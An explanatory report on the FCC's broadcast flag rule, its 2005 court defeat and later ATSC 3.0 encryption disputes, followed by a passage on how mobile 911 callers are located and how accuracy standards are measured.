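The device's protections also had to resist tampering by "an ordinary user using generally-available tools or equipment". The FCC's list of such tools includes screwdrivers, soldering irons and debuggers, which let a user watch other software run. It excludes tools designed specifically to defeat the protections, so a product would not have broken the rule merely because such a tool worked on it.

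The studios and 5C had asked for protection that would hold against experts, with detailed rules on how to build a receiver. The FCC sided with the computer industry, which had proposed that the protection need only hold against ordinary users. The FCC quoted the MPAA's own comparison of the flag to a door lock, which is worth having even though some burglars can pick it.

A demodulator chip on its own cannot comply with these rules, because it has no outputs to protect. The FCC therefore allowed chip makers to sell to other companies only if the buyers promised in writing to put the chips into compliant products or to resell them on the same terms. The buyers had to file these promises with the FCC, which would make them public.

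### Products inside and outside the rule

The mandate covered any product with a tuner for over-the-air digital television, including recorders and computer tuner cards. Cable and satellite companies that carried a marked program had to pass on the flag or protect the program in an equivalent way. They could not restrict programs that the station had left unmarked.

DVD players, digital video recorders and computers without digital tuners were exempt, according to TV Technology's *FCC Adopts Anti-Piracy Protection For DTV* (2003). But a recorder without a tuner would still have needed an approved technology to accept a marked program from a compliant television's digital output. The rule also left out products made in the United States solely for export. It had no specific exemption for professional receivers or test equipment, which surprised a columnist in TV Technology's *The Impact of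 the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation*.

### How a protection technology won approval

Since marked programs could leave a device digitally only under approved protection, the list of approved technologies mattered as much as the flag. The studios and 5C proposed four ways onto it:

- Three major studios or broadcast groups, including at least two studios, use or approve the technology.
- Two major studios use or approve it, and ten large device makers license it.
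- It protects programs at least as well as a technology already on the list.
- The license of an approved technology names it as acceptable.

The studios called this approval by the market. Critics pointed out that the first two ways required the studios' consent and that the other two depended on technologies already approved. The FCC agreed that one industry would have too much control and decided to review technologies itself under an interim procedure. An applicant had to describe its technology, analyze the protection it provided and, if it planned to license the technology publicly, show that the terms were reasonable. Opponents had 20 days to object, and the applicant had 10 days to reply. The FCC expected to rule on disputed cases within 90 days after that.

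The FCC opened the first round in January 2004, received 13 applications and approved all of them on August 4, some with conditions. It listed them in a news release (FCC, 2004).

| Type | Technology | Owner or licensing body |
|---|---|---|
| Protects a digital connection | Digital Transmission Content Protection (DTCP) | Digital Transmission Licensing Administrator, for 5C |
| | High Bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) | Digital Content Protection, LLC |
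| | TiVoGuard | TiVo |
| Protects a recording | Content Protection Recordable Media | 4C Entity |
| | Vidi, for recordable DVDs | Philips and Hewlett-Packard |
| | MagicGate, in four versions | Sony |
| | D-VHS, a digital videotape format | JVC |
| Manages rights across devices | Windows Media Digital Rights Management | Microsoft |
| | Helix | RealNetworks |
| | SmartRight | Thomson and partners |

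DTCP is one such technology. Before a television sends a program to a recorder, the two devices exchange keys to prove that each follows the DTCP rules. The television then encrypts the program, and the recorder can make as many copies as its owner likes, all encrypted. If someone extracts the keys from a device and copies them into others, the licensing body can add that device to a revocation list, which new programs and equipment carry. Other devices then stop exchanging programs with it.

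The studios also wanted programs to stay near the home. The FCC's *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004) describes two limits that DTCP's owners agreed to for programs sent over internet connections. A program could pass through no more than three routers, and a message between the two devices had to make the round trip within 7 milliseconds. The FCC considered the router limit too weak alone, because a user could evade it with a virtual private network, which wraps the data so that routers along the way are not counted. A time limit is harder to evade, because no signal travels faster than light, but it measures distance only loosely. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 7-millisecond round trip would in theory allow a device 700 kilometers away. Delays in network equipment would usually have made the real range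 much shorter.

TiVo, which made recorders that store programs on a hard disk, refused any distance limit. Its TiVoGuard system let a customer send recordings over the internet among up to ten devices on the same account. The MPAA opposed the application, and the National Football League worried that fans could watch games outside the regions where it had sold them. The FCC approved TiVoGuard because the agency aimed to stop "indiscriminate" redistribution, which did not include customers moving recordings between a few of their own devices. The studios asked for partial reconsideration. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an internet civil liberties group, opposed their request in CDT (2004), arguing that the FCC had struck a careful balance around a narrow goal.

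The FCC approved thirteen technologies but expected DTCP to become the main standard, because it was the only approved connection technology that was both open to other manufacturers and compatible with copying. Manufacturers that licensed DTCP had to promise not to enforce their own patents against other licensees if the technology needed those patents. Martin (2004) worried in *Statement of Commissioner Kevin J. Martin* that this clause could hinder competition and innovation.

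### One film, three devices

Suppose the rules had taken effect and a station broadcast a marked high-definition film in the fall of 2005. A viewer with a new, compliant television sends the film through a DTCP output to a new recorder and keeps a copy. If she puts the copy on a file-sharing network, nobody can play it, because it is encrypted. But her television also has analog outputs that deliver the film in high definition without protection, and with suitable equipment she could turn that signal back into an ordinary digital file. Engineers called this the "analog hole", and the FCC admitted that it had no immediate remedy.

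Her neighbor has a digital receiver from 2003. It does not check for the flag, so if it has a digital output, he can record the film without protection and upload a perfect copy. Zenith told the FCC that most of its 2004 models would have no digital outputs, which would have limited the number of such receivers.

A third viewer watches on a computer with a new tuner card. The card may not send the film unencrypted and compressed over a connection inside the computer that the user can easily reach. It must protect the film on its way to the viewing software, which must obey the same limits on outputs and recordings. The computer may send the film to an unprotected digital monitor at no more than 350,000 pixels per frame, about a sixth of the number in the most detailed high-definition picture.

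| Device | Way out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New television | Approved digital output | Encrypted copies that only compatible equipment can play |
| New television | Analog output | No protection |
| Receiver from 2003 | Digital output, if it has one | No protection; a perfect copy |
| Computer with a new tuner card | Recording on its hard disk | Tied to that computer, or under an approved method |
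| Computer with a new tuner card | Digital monitor without protection | Reduced picture |
| Computer with an old tuner card | Recording on its hard disk | No protection; a perfect copy |

The compliant digital routes stayed protected, but one unprotected copy is enough for a file-sharing network, and either the neighbor or the owner of an old tuner card could supply it. The flag would have made it harder for most viewers to upload a film, but it would have done much less to stop people from finding a copy that someone else had uploaded.

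### Keeping good programs on free television

Supporters argued that free television could not compete for programs if only pay channels could protect them. Commissioner Jonathan Adelstein, who dissented from parts of the order, accepted this concern and pointed out that people who could not afford cable had the most to lose if the best programs left the public airwaves.

Supporters answered the complaint that the flag's protection had gaps by calling it a "speed bump". The FCC compared it with the encryption on DVDs. Hackers had broken that encryption and posted the software online, yet DVD sales and rentals brought in a record $11.6 billion in 2002, more than the film industry's box office. The comparison supports the FCC's point that a business can do well with imperfect protection, but it does not show that the protection caused the success. People may have bought DVDs because they were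 convenient and reasonably priced, in which case the studios could have prospered on free television without a flag.

The evidence that the flag was needed was also thin. EFF's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commissions*, a summary of the opponents' case in court, argues that the FCC relied on the studios' own statements and had no record of anyone distributing high-definition broadcasts unlawfully online. The FCC answered that waiting for proof would have let millions of unprotected receivers into homes. That is a fair reason to act early, but acting early left the agency dependent on predictions from the companies that would benefit. Adelstein wanted the FCC to set up a way to check whether the flag was keeping valuable programs on free television, but the order did not include one.

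### Lawful copying and permission to build

Opponents said the flag was too weak to stop pirates and too strict for everyone else. These complaints were consistent because the tamper standard assumed an ordinary user, so it would have most reliably stopped people with no special skill and often no unlawful purpose.

American copyright law allows some copying without permission, called fair use, and lets anyone copy older works and government speeches. A receiver cannot detect a viewer's reason for copying. Welborn gives the example of a student who could not email herself a project containing a marked clip, because no approved system worked with email. Adelstein mentioned a parent who wanted to send relatives a news clip of a child receiving an award. He and Commissioner Michael Copps objected that stations could put the flag on news and on works with no copyright.

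The FCC replied that the flag "in no way limits or prevents" copying and left copyright law unchanged. This was mostly true for copies at home, although the approved D-VHS format restricted further copies of a recording, and the FCC accepted it on condition that JVC loosened the restriction. The reply was weaker for sending clips to other people. The FCC hoped that new technologies would allow secure transmission over the internet, but TiVoGuard allowed transmission only to devices on the customer's own account. The FCC also refused to exempt news, because it did not want to decide which programs counted as news, and broadcasters argued that local news had commercial value too.

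The last objection concerned who may design a device. Without the flag, a company could sell a new kind of recorder and defend it in court if the studios sued. Under the flag, any new way of moving marked programs digitally between devices would generally have needed the FCC's approval first. EFF's summary gives the example of the videocassette recorder, which the Supreme Court found in 1984 to have lawful uses because taping a program to watch later was fair use. If the FCC had required changes to the recorder a few years earlier, the Court might never have considered whether such taping was legal.

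The FCC could answer that it had approved every applicant, including TiVo, in a little over six months, and that its review had taken a veto away from the studios. But the applicants were established companies or their licensing bodies. Volunteers who write open-source software, which anyone may read and change, would have had more trouble getting approval, because a user could delete the code that obeys the flag. EFF therefore asked the FCC to exempt software receivers, but the FCC granted no exemption and asked for more comments.

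## The 2005 court decision and the limits of the FCC's power over devices

On May 6, 2005, the D.C. Circuit struck down the broadcast flag in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. Nine organizations had challenged the rule, and none of them made televisions. One was Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, whose announcement of the ruling lists the others as EFF, two consumer groups and five library associations. They argued that the FCC had no power to make the rule, that the rule conflicted with copyright law, and that the FCC had not justified it properly. The court based its decision on the first argument alone. Before reaching that argument, it had to decide whether libraries could challenge a rule about television receivers.

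### Whether the libraries could sue

A federal court can hear a case only if the party suing has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the disputed rule caused and that a ruling could remedy. An association can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them has standing and the case relates to the association's purpose.

The nine groups thought their standing was obvious. Their opening brief said in general terms that their members would lose lawful uses of programs and pay more for equipment. The FCC did not dispute this, but the MPAA, which had joined the case on the FCC's side, questioned it in a single paragraph. The judges were still unsure after oral argument in February, and Judge Harry Edwards explained their doubts on March 15 in a preliminary opinion, *American Library Association, et al., Petitioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (Edwards, 2005).

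Edwards accepted that the groups had made a reasonable mistake and gave them two weeks to file sworn statements. The court wanted to know whether any member stored television broadcasts and sent copies to distant places, and exactly how the flag would interfere with that. It also asked whether any member was a school covered by the TEACH Act, a 2002 law that allows some use of copyrighted works in online teaching. The court allowed the groups to describe other injuries, but not the higher price of electronics.

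Judge David Sentelle dissented and would have dismissed the case. He thought the groups had already had their chance and that the majority was giving them a "road map" for creating standing that their existing evidence did not show. If one more judge had agreed, the flag would probably have taken effect that July without any ruling on whether it was legal.

The groups filed their *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (American Library Association, 2005) on March 29, with 13 sworn statements. The court relied on the statement from Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University. Her library was helping a language professor put short clips of a Univision show online, behind a password, for students in a distance-learning Spanish course. The FCC did not dispute that this use was lawful. The court found a substantial probability that the flag would prevent it.

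The MPAA replied that any harm would come from manufacturers, who might one day win approval for equipment that allowed such uses. The court called this argument "specious". The library could share its clips now but probably could not once the rule took effect, and it could go on sharing them if the court struck the rule down.

Opponents had objected to the FCC that a receiver cannot distinguish lawful copying from piracy, but the FCC dismissed the objection. In court, the libraries were able to show an injury because of this same flaw, which allowed the judges to hear the case.

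### The test for ancillary jurisdiction

The FCC had based the flag entirely on its ancillary jurisdiction. Supporters of the flag had cited section 336 of the Communications Act, which covers licenses for digital television, as a source of authority. Opponents pointed out that that section deals with stations and the quality of their signals, and the FCC did not rely on it.

Ancillary jurisdiction comes from Title I of the Communications Act of 1934, the part that creates the FCC and describes its field in general terms. A rule based on it must meet two conditions:

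1. The subject of the rule must fall within the FCC's general jurisdiction, which covers "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio".
2. The rule must be "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's duties, meaning that it helps the agency do a job Congress has actually given it.

The Supreme Court developed this test in three cases about cable television, which the FCC had begun to regulate without any express grant of power. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968), the Court allowed the FCC to regulate cable as far as its broadcasting duties required. In 1972 it upheld a rule that larger cable systems must offer programs of their own. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who cast the deciding vote, wrote that the FCC's position "strains the outer limits" of its jurisdiction. In 1979 the Court ruled that the FCC had gone too far by requiring cable systems to open channels to outsiders.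 Congress had forbidden the FCC to treat broadcasters as common carriers, companies that must carry anyone's messages, so the FCC could not use its broadcasting duties to impose that role on cable.

Those cases were mainly about the second condition, because a cable system obviously communicates by wire. The flag failed the first.

### Why the flag failed it

The 1934 act defines radio communication to include the transmission itself and "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" that are "incidental to such transmission". The FCC argued that its general jurisdiction therefore covered televisions, since a television is an apparatus for receiving transmissions.

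The court thought the FCC had overlooked the word "incidental". The FCC's general jurisdiction covers a television while it is receiving a transmission, because the set is then incidental to that transmission. This jurisdiction ends once the program has arrived, because the set is no longer taking part in communication by radio.

The court agreed with the libraries that a station can transmit without the flag, that the flag does not affect whether a set can receive the signal, and that it does nothing until the transmission is over. For example, if a viewer recorded a film from a digital station on Monday and tried to copy the recording to another device on Tuesday, the flag rule would have determined whether the copy worked, even though the copying involved no broadcast.

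This reasoning fits a live program less well. A compliant television would have controlled its digital outputs while it was still receiving the program, so the rule would have applied during the broadcast as well as after it. The court's distinction still holds if it is between receiving a program and passing it on. But the opinion describes it as a difference in timing, which makes it sound simpler than it is.

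Two earlier cases supported the court's reading. In 1972 a citizens' group asked the FCC to halt construction of the Sears Tower in Chicago because the building would cause ghost images on televisions across the area. The FCC answered that it had no power over a skyscraper, and another federal appeals court agreed, rejecting the idea that the agency could regulate anything that affects communications. In 2002 the MPAA persuaded the D.C. Circuit that Title I did not let the FCC require video description. The court quoted that decision against the broadcast flag rule, which the MPAA was now defending.

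Because the flag failed the first condition, the strength of the FCC's policy case did not matter. The agency had argued that the flag would encourage diverse programming and speed the move to digital television, but both arguments concerned the second condition.

### The argument from silence

The FCC also argued that nothing in the law prevented it from acting. It told the court that it had "discretion" to use "broad authority" over communications equipment "when the need arises", even in areas it had never regulated. It admitted that it had never used ancillary jurisdiction over makers of consumer equipment in this way, but argued that earlier circumstances might not have called for it and that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. Congress had limited the FCC's authority over receivers in particular laws, none of which mentioned a flag, and the FCC argued that those limits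 applied only to the subjects of those laws.

The court called this "an extraordinary proposition". An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so if a statute doesn't address a matter, the agency has no power over it. The court quoted its own earlier warning that agencies would otherwise enjoy "virtually limitless hegemony".

The FCC then asked the court to defer to its reading of the 1934 act under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, since overruled, that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The court replied that an agency received this deference only on subjects Congress had put under its authority, so the FCC could not use deference to prove that it had that authority. The court also quoted the Supreme Court's remark that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". The FCC was claiming broad power over what every digital receiver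 does with a program, based on a 70-year-old definition.

Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the broadcast flag in 2003, but wrote that she had doubted the FCC's jurisdiction and that the agency should be wary of major new rules "where Congress has not spoken". She hoped a court would review the order before it took effect.

### What the older receiver laws implied

The court said it could have decided the case on the 1934 act alone, but it also considered two later laws because they showed what Congress had believed about the FCC's powers.

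The first was the 1962 law on UHF tuners. Congress had narrowed that law so that the FCC could not control television design, and in 1980 the D.C. Circuit had held the agency to those limits. If Title I already gave the FCC general power over receivers, the law would have been unnecessary and its limits pointless. The court added that an agency without ancillary power over the quality of UHF reception could hardly have such power over what a set does when it is not receiving a signal.

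The second was the Communications Amendments Act of 1982, which let the FCC require home electronics to withstand radio interference. House and Senate negotiators explained that voluntary industry efforts had not always worked and that FCC authority was "now necessary". The FCC argued that Congress's real aim was to stop states and cities from regulating interference. The court found that aim in the negotiators' report too, but treated it as secondary because it appeared several paragraphs later and was introduced by the word "further".

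Before the FCC adopted the flag, Philips had similarly argued to the agency that if the agency's view were right, Congress would never have needed to pass laws about particular features of consumer electronics. Congress had passed such laws, including the caption decoder law of 1990 and the V-chip provision of 1996. Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has, so these laws alone are limited evidence that the FCC lacked the power. The evidence is stronger here because the FCC had previously told Congress that it lacked such authority.

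### Three other rules before the same court

The D.C. Circuit did not object to device mandates as such. Three other cases show how much depended on the statute behind each rule.

| Case | What the FCC required | Main legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consumer Electronics Association v. FCC* (2003) | Digital tuners in new televisions | The 1962 law on television receivers | Upheld |
| *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005) | Receivers that obey the broadcast flag | Title I alone | Struck down |
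| *Nuvio v. FCC* (2006) | 911 service from internet telephone companies | Title I, with section 251(e) on telephone numbers | Upheld |
| *EchoStar v. FCC* (2013) | Limits on the copying restrictions that satellite companies could impose | Section 629 on the retail sale of set-top boxes | Struck down |

The FCC adopted both the tuner order and the flag to help the move to digital television, and both set requirements for what manufacturers built. A digital tuner probably added more to the price of a set than the flag would have. But the 1962 law gave the FCC power over whether a set could receive every television channel, and a set needs a digital tuner to receive digital channels.

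*Nuvio* shows that the FCC still had ancillary jurisdiction after the broadcast flag decision. In 2005 the FCC gave companies that connect internet calls to the ordinary telephone network 120 days to provide 911 service. A telephone call is communication by wire from beginning to end, so the first condition was easy to meet. The FCC could also rely on section 251(e), which gives it authority over telephone numbers and makes 911 the national emergency number. The companies that sued mostly challenged the deadline, and the court accepted the FCC's judgment that the danger to callers justified it.

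*EchoStar* concerned encoding rules, which limit television providers' restrictions on what their customers record. These rules were nearly the opposite of the broadcast flag, because they protected viewers from copy controls. The FCC relied mainly on section 629, which requires it to ensure that people can buy set-top boxes from companies other than their television provider. The court did not think that this duty extended to the copying terms on satellite programs. The FCC referred to this defeat in *Authorizing Permissive Use of the “Next Generation” Broadcast Television Standard* (2025), when it asked whether it had authority to adopt encoding rules for broadcasts.

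The court decisions against the studios in 2005 and against viewers in 2013 had much the same basis. An agency needs a statute that covers a device function before it can require that function or protect the public from it.

### What the ruling left open

The court canceled only the part of the FCC's order that required new receivers to recognize and obey the flag. It did not rule on the copyright argument or decide whether the flag was good policy, whether it would have worked, or whether the FCC had weighed the evidence fairly.

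The court's decision left Congress free to require a broadcast flag, either by giving the FCC express authority or by writing the requirement into a statute itself. Opponents might then have challenged the requirement on constitutional grounds, which the court had no reason to consider.

The flag's supporters therefore went to Congress. After the ruling, the U.S. Senate held a hearing to consider whether Congress should give the FCC the authority that the court had found it lacked. The senator who opened the hearing recalled that he and others had asked the FCC to deal with piracy, and said that manufacturers had already begun to develop compliant devices. He also mentioned the libraries' fear that a new law would restrict the rights of consumers and teachers to copy and share programs.

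A large communications bill from the Senate Commerce Committee in 2006 would have given the FCC authority to require the broadcast flag, but the full Senate never voted on it. The studios had needed only three of the FCC's five votes in 2003, but after the ruling they needed both houses of Congress to pass a measure whose benefits most viewers would never have noticed.

### Copy control without a mandate

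Broadcasters later found a way to control copying that did not depend on the FCC imposing rules on manufacturers. In 2017 the FCC allowed stations to start using a new transmission standard, ATSC 3.0, also called Next Gen TV. It offers sharper pictures, can carry data in the same form as the internet, and lets stations encrypt their programs.

The FCC rejected encryption in 2003 because every digital set already sold would have needed new equipment. That objection is much weaker for ATSC 3.0, since most existing sets cannot receive the new signals anyway. For now, stations that adopt the standard must still broadcast their main channel in the older format, ATSC 1.0, so that viewers with old sets can watch it. They usually do this from a partner station's transmitter.

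The private ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA) runs the encryption program. Its founders are ABC, CBS, Fox, NBCUniversal, Univision and Pearl TV, a group of large station owners. A station encrypts its broadcast with Widevine, a Google system that streaming services also use. A receiver needs the right key to show the broadcast, and to get one its manufacturer must accept A3SA's terms and have the product certified. The broadcast flag needed a federal rule because, unlike the encryption, a receiver could have ignored it and still shown the picture.

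| | Broadcast flag | ATSC 3.0 encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Unscrambled, with a marker | Scrambled |
| Why a manufacturer complies | An FCC rule | The product cannot show the program otherwise |
| Who approves the technology | The FCC | A3SA |
| Receiver that does not comply | Shows the program and can copy it freely | Cannot show the program |

The best-known device that cannot decrypt protected programs is the HDHomeRun, a SiliconDust box that takes an antenna signal and passes it to other screens in the home. It was the first ATSC 3.0 receiver box on the market, in October 2020, and by 2025 it was the best-selling one on Amazon. SiliconDust and Pearl TV blame each other for the lack of decryption. A lawyer for Pearl TV told the FCC that the box lacks a necessary Widevine license and uses a chip from a subsidiary of Huawei, the Chinese company that the FCC considers a security threat.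 SiliconDust answered that the requirements were invented seven months after it had certified several player devices.

People who bought SiliconDust's box to watch free television lost channels when stations began to encrypt their broadcasts. Thousands of viewers have written to the FCC to oppose encryption. In 2004 TiVo took a similar dispute with the studios to the FCC, which ruled for TiVo and published its reasons. But SiliconDust has to satisfy a body that its opponents founded, although it can still complain to the FCC.

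A3SA has promised viewers some of the freedoms they have today. Its encoding rules allow people to record encrypted broadcasts, make unlimited copies, keep them indefinitely, skip advertisements and use analog outputs at full resolution. These promises are at least as permissive as the flag would have been, but they apply only while a station also sends the program in the old format. In October 2025 the FCC proposed to let stations stop broadcasting in that format. The promises would lapse for each program when its station did so, unless A3SA or the FCC extended them.

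### The FCC's questions of 2025

The FCC did not propose any limits on encryption in its 2025 notice. It acknowledged "widespread consumer frustration" and asked what it should do and what authority it had to do it.

The FCC's position is stronger than it was in 2003 if it regulates stations instead of receivers. Stations operate under FCC licenses and encrypt signals before and during transmission, so the objection that defeated the flag would not apply. Critics can also cite the Communications Act, which defines broadcasting as transmission "intended to be received by the public". The FCC has long treated encryption that makes programs unusable without a decoder as a sign that a service is not broadcasting. In 2017 it expected that free ATSC 3.0 programs would still count as broadcasting, even if encrypted, as long as viewers did not need special equipment supplied and programmed by the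 broadcaster. It has now asked whether A3SA's encryption program meets the definition.

The old tuner law adds another complication. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) wants the FCC to require ATSC 3.0 tuners in all new televisions. About 14 million ATSC 3.0 receivers had been sold by the time of the notice, in a country with 125 million television households. Manufacturers oppose the requirement, and their trade group, now called the Consumer Technology Association, compared six similar 55-inch sets and found that those with the new tuner cost $80 more on average.

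The FCC has asked whether a television that picks up an encrypted signal but cannot show it is "adequately receiving" the channel, in the words of the 1962 law. If the FCC decides it is not, every manufacturer would need approval from A3SA, a private body, to sell a television. All new sets would then be subject to A3SA's terms on copying, under a statute that Congress passed to help UHF stations. Public Knowledge, EFF and other groups warned that the FCC would "outsource the operability of broadcast reception to a private entity". A court might reject that reading, since the D.C. Circuit has construed the 1962 law narrowly, but the law does at least expressly authorize the FCC to require tuners.

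Signal signing, a related feature, would give A3SA influence over stations too. It attaches a digital certificate to a broadcast to prove that it came from a licensed station and that nobody has altered it. The station owner Weigel Broadcasting told the FCC that A3SA plans a date, known as "high noon", after which certified receivers will not show unsigned signals, whether or not they are encrypted. Weigel says that A3SA is the only practical source of certificates, which cost $998 a year, and that it can revoke them. A station with a valid federal license could then disappear from viewers' screens because of a dispute with a private company. Signing also protects viewers against forged broadcasts, and the FCC has asked whether it should require or supervise it.

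### The dispute in 2026

The FCC took a last round of comments until February 18, 2026, under a public notice (FCC, 2025). Public Knowledge (2026) argued that stations must not lock their main channel and that doing so conflicts with First Amendment principles. NAB cited A3SA's encoding rules as evidence that broadcasters would respect what viewers were used to, and wanted the industry to set the timetable for signal signing.

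During the year the argument turned to emergency alerts, which Weigel claimed the new system threatened. A3SA blamed the way two devices handled encryption, according to Winslow (2026), in *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*. In the fall SiliconDust urged stations to turn encryption off for a nationwide test of the alert system, and told the FCC that they had the time and ability to do so, as Kurz (2026) reported in *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*. SiliconDust said that three services did and most of the others stayed encrypted, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Silicondust* (2026). SiliconDust has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the test raised a reasonable concern that viewers whose receivers have no decryption key could miss a warning on an encrypted channel, even with good reception.

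FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has become more cautious about the new broadcast standard, ATSC 3.0, as a whole. The 2025 notice called it "the future of broadcast television", but Carr said at a conference on December 2, 2026 that the FCC was not "all in" on it (Tayloe and Daneman, 2026, *Carr: FCC Isn't 'All In' on ATSC 3.0*). He listed alternatives, including a rival technology called 5G broadcast, an auction of broadcasters' frequencies and doing nothing. An executive of the station owner Gray said at the conference that broadcasters "desperately" needed an end date for the old format because manufacturers would not commit to the new equipment without one. Carr expected the FCC to consider the future of the broadcast frequencies in 2027.

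## Emergency phone location: how a caller is found and how accuracy is measured

A phone's reported position always has some error, so the FCC had to decide how large an error to accept, in what share of calls, and over how wide an area to measure compliance. The broadcast flag needed no such thresholds because a television would have either obeyed it or ignored it. The FCC has revised the location standard several times since 1996, partly because carriers could meet it while callers in some places remained hard to find.

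### Why a mobile call had no address

When someone dials 911 from a landline, the call center can look up the number in a database to find the address where the line was installed. A mobile phone has no fixed location, so its owner may be calling from a highway two states away from her billing address. If she is lost or injured, she may be unable to explain where she is.

The network could identify only the tower that had picked up the call. It chose a call center based on that tower and sometimes chose the wrong one, because a tower near a county line serves people on both sides. The problem persisted and eventually prompted the FCC's *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024).

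The FCC's *Compatibility of Wireless Services With Enhanced 911* (1996) set out the original rules in two phases. Phase I required carriers to send the caller's number and the location of the tower by April 1, 1998. The call center could then call back if the line dropped, but rescuers might still have several square miles to search. Phase II required carriers to send the phone's latitude and longitude by October 1, 2001. Both phases applied only where a call center had requested the data and could use it, and where carriers had a way to recover their costs.

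### Comparing arrival times at several towers

In 1996 the FCC believed that only equipment in the carriers' networks could locate phones effectively, according to the FCC's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999). The main network method relies on the speed of radio signals, which travel about 300 meters in a microsecond (a millionth of a second). It works in three steps:

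1. The phone transmits, and at least three towers with synchronized clocks record when the signal arrives. The towers do not know exactly when the phone sent it, so they can use only the differences between their arrival times.
2. Suppose the signal reaches tower A two microseconds before tower B. The phone must then be 600 meters closer to A than to B. Many points fit that description, and together they form a curve called a hyperbola.
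3. The difference between tower A and a third tower, C, gives a second curve. The phone is where the two curves cross.

If a clock is off by a tenth of a microsecond, the calculated difference in distance is off by 30 meters. A signal that bounces off a building before it reaches a tower arrives late, so the phone seems farther away than it is.

The method fails when fewer than three towers can detect the phone. In much of Alaska, a single tower serves each community, and the next one may be far beyond the phone's range. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2010) let carriers exclude such places from their results for eight years. The agency worried that carriers might otherwise shut down service there, which would leave callers worse off because they could not reach 911 at all.

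Even three towers may not be enough to locate a caller if they stand in a line, as they often do along a rural highway. Suppose a driver has walked 100 meters into a field north of the road, and the nearest tower is 5 kilometers away along it. Her distance from the road adds only 1 meter to the signal's path to that tower, a delay of about 3 billionths of a second, and even less to its path to towers farther away. The network can estimate how far along the highway she is but not how far she is from it. It also cannot determine which side of the road she is on, because a phone the same distance south of the road would produce identical arrival times. Rural carriers told the FCC that they might need "an extraordinary number of additional antenna sites" just to locate callers.

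### Satellite positioning with help from the network

Handset methods rely mainly on the phone to find its own location. Each satellite in the Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcasts its position and the time. The phone measures how long the signal took to arrive and converts this into a distance, which places the phone on a sphere around the satellite. Three such spheres meet at two points, one of which is usually far from the Earth's surface and can be ruled out.

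This would work with three satellites if the phone had a perfect clock. A phone's clock is much less precise than a satellite's, and an error of one microsecond would change every distance by 300 meters. The phone therefore treats its clock error as another unknown. If *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the amount by which the phone's clock runs ahead, then for each satellite:

distance = *c* × (measured travel time − *b*)

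The phone has four unknowns, its three coordinates and *b*, so it needs four satellites.

Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, and a phone on its own may need half a minute or more to find them and read their data. In assisted GPS, the carrier's network sends the phone data on which satellites are overhead and where they are, so the phone can find their signals faster.

Anything that blocks the sky weakens this method. Verizon Wireless told the FCC that trees obstruct the path between satellite and phone, and that heavier forest makes a GPS position harder to get. Tall buildings along a street block part of the sky and reflect signals. A phone deep inside a large building may receive no usable satellite signal.

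Satellites work well in open country, where towers are scarce, but buildings block their signals in cities, where towers are more plentiful. Some carriers combined satellite and tower methods or used something in between. In 2000 the carrier VoiceStream got permission to use a system that required changes to both phones and the network. As a temporary fallback, VoiceStream had to locate 67% of all callers to within 1,000 meters, according to the FCC's *Request for waiver of E911 Phase II regulations*.

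Most phones now use device-based hybrid location. Google's version is the Emergency Location Service, and Apple's is Hybridized Emergency Location. Both combine satellite signals with information from cell towers and nearby Wi-Fi access points. The phone can often detect Wi-Fi indoors, and it estimates its position from a map of access points compiled from many users' phones. In the six cities where carriers report on live calls, the share of 911 calls using these systems rose from 17% in 2017 to 80% in 2022, according to the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025).

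### Accuracy as a share of calls

Since 1999 the FCC has expressed horizontal accuracy as a percentile standard, which sets the share of calls that must be located within a given distance of the caller's true position. The 1996 order described its target similarly, as 125 meters in 67% of cases, but the FCC used a different statistical measure until 1999.

The 1996 rule in practice excluded handset methods. It required location for every 911 call in a participating area from a fixed date, and phones already in use had no GPS. In 1999 the FCC let carriers introduce new phones gradually. In return it set a stricter standard for handset methods, to compensate for the time it would take customers to replace their old phones:

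- **Network methods:** 67% of calls within 100 meters and 95% within 300 meters.
- **Handset methods:** 67% of calls within 50 meters and 95% within 150 meters.

Suppose a carrier tests a handset method with 20 calls from known positions. The errors, in meters, are 6, 9, 12, 14, 18, 21, 25, 28, 31, 35, 38, 42, 46, 49, 63, 80, 95, 120, 140 and 900. To pass, the carrier must locate at least 67% of the calls within 50 meters, which means 14 of the 20, and at least 95% within 150 meters, which means 19. It has exactly 14 and 19, so it passes, even though it placed one caller 900 meters from her true position. It would still pass if that error were 9 kilometers, because the standard sets no limit for the worst 5% of calls. But if the 140-meter error had been 160 meters, only 18 calls would have met the second limit, and the carrier would have failed.

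The 1999 order dropped the older measure, root mean square error. To calculate it, a tester squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root of the average. For the 20 calls above, the result is 209 meters, but without the last call it is only 59 meters. The FCC considered percentiles "more workable and understandable". They describe the typical call better when a few errors are extreme, but they don't show how large those errors are.

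A dispatcher also can't tell from a percentile how accurate the location of a particular call is. The 2010 order therefore required carriers to send an estimate of the uncertainty in each position when a call center asked for it. In 2015 the FCC set a uniform confidence level of 90% for these estimates. If the phone reports an uncertainty of 30 meters, the caller should be within 30 meters of the reported point nine times out of ten. The Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO), which represents call center staff, had explained that responders who arrive and see no emergency can search nearby if the uncertainty is small, but may need more people if it is large.

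### How averaging hid rural failures

The share of calls located to within 50 meters also depends on which calls a carrier counts. Urgent Communications' *FCC sets E911 deadlines* reports that carriers had traditionally averaged their results across a whole state or region, which concealed areas where the location data was "almost worthless" to responders.

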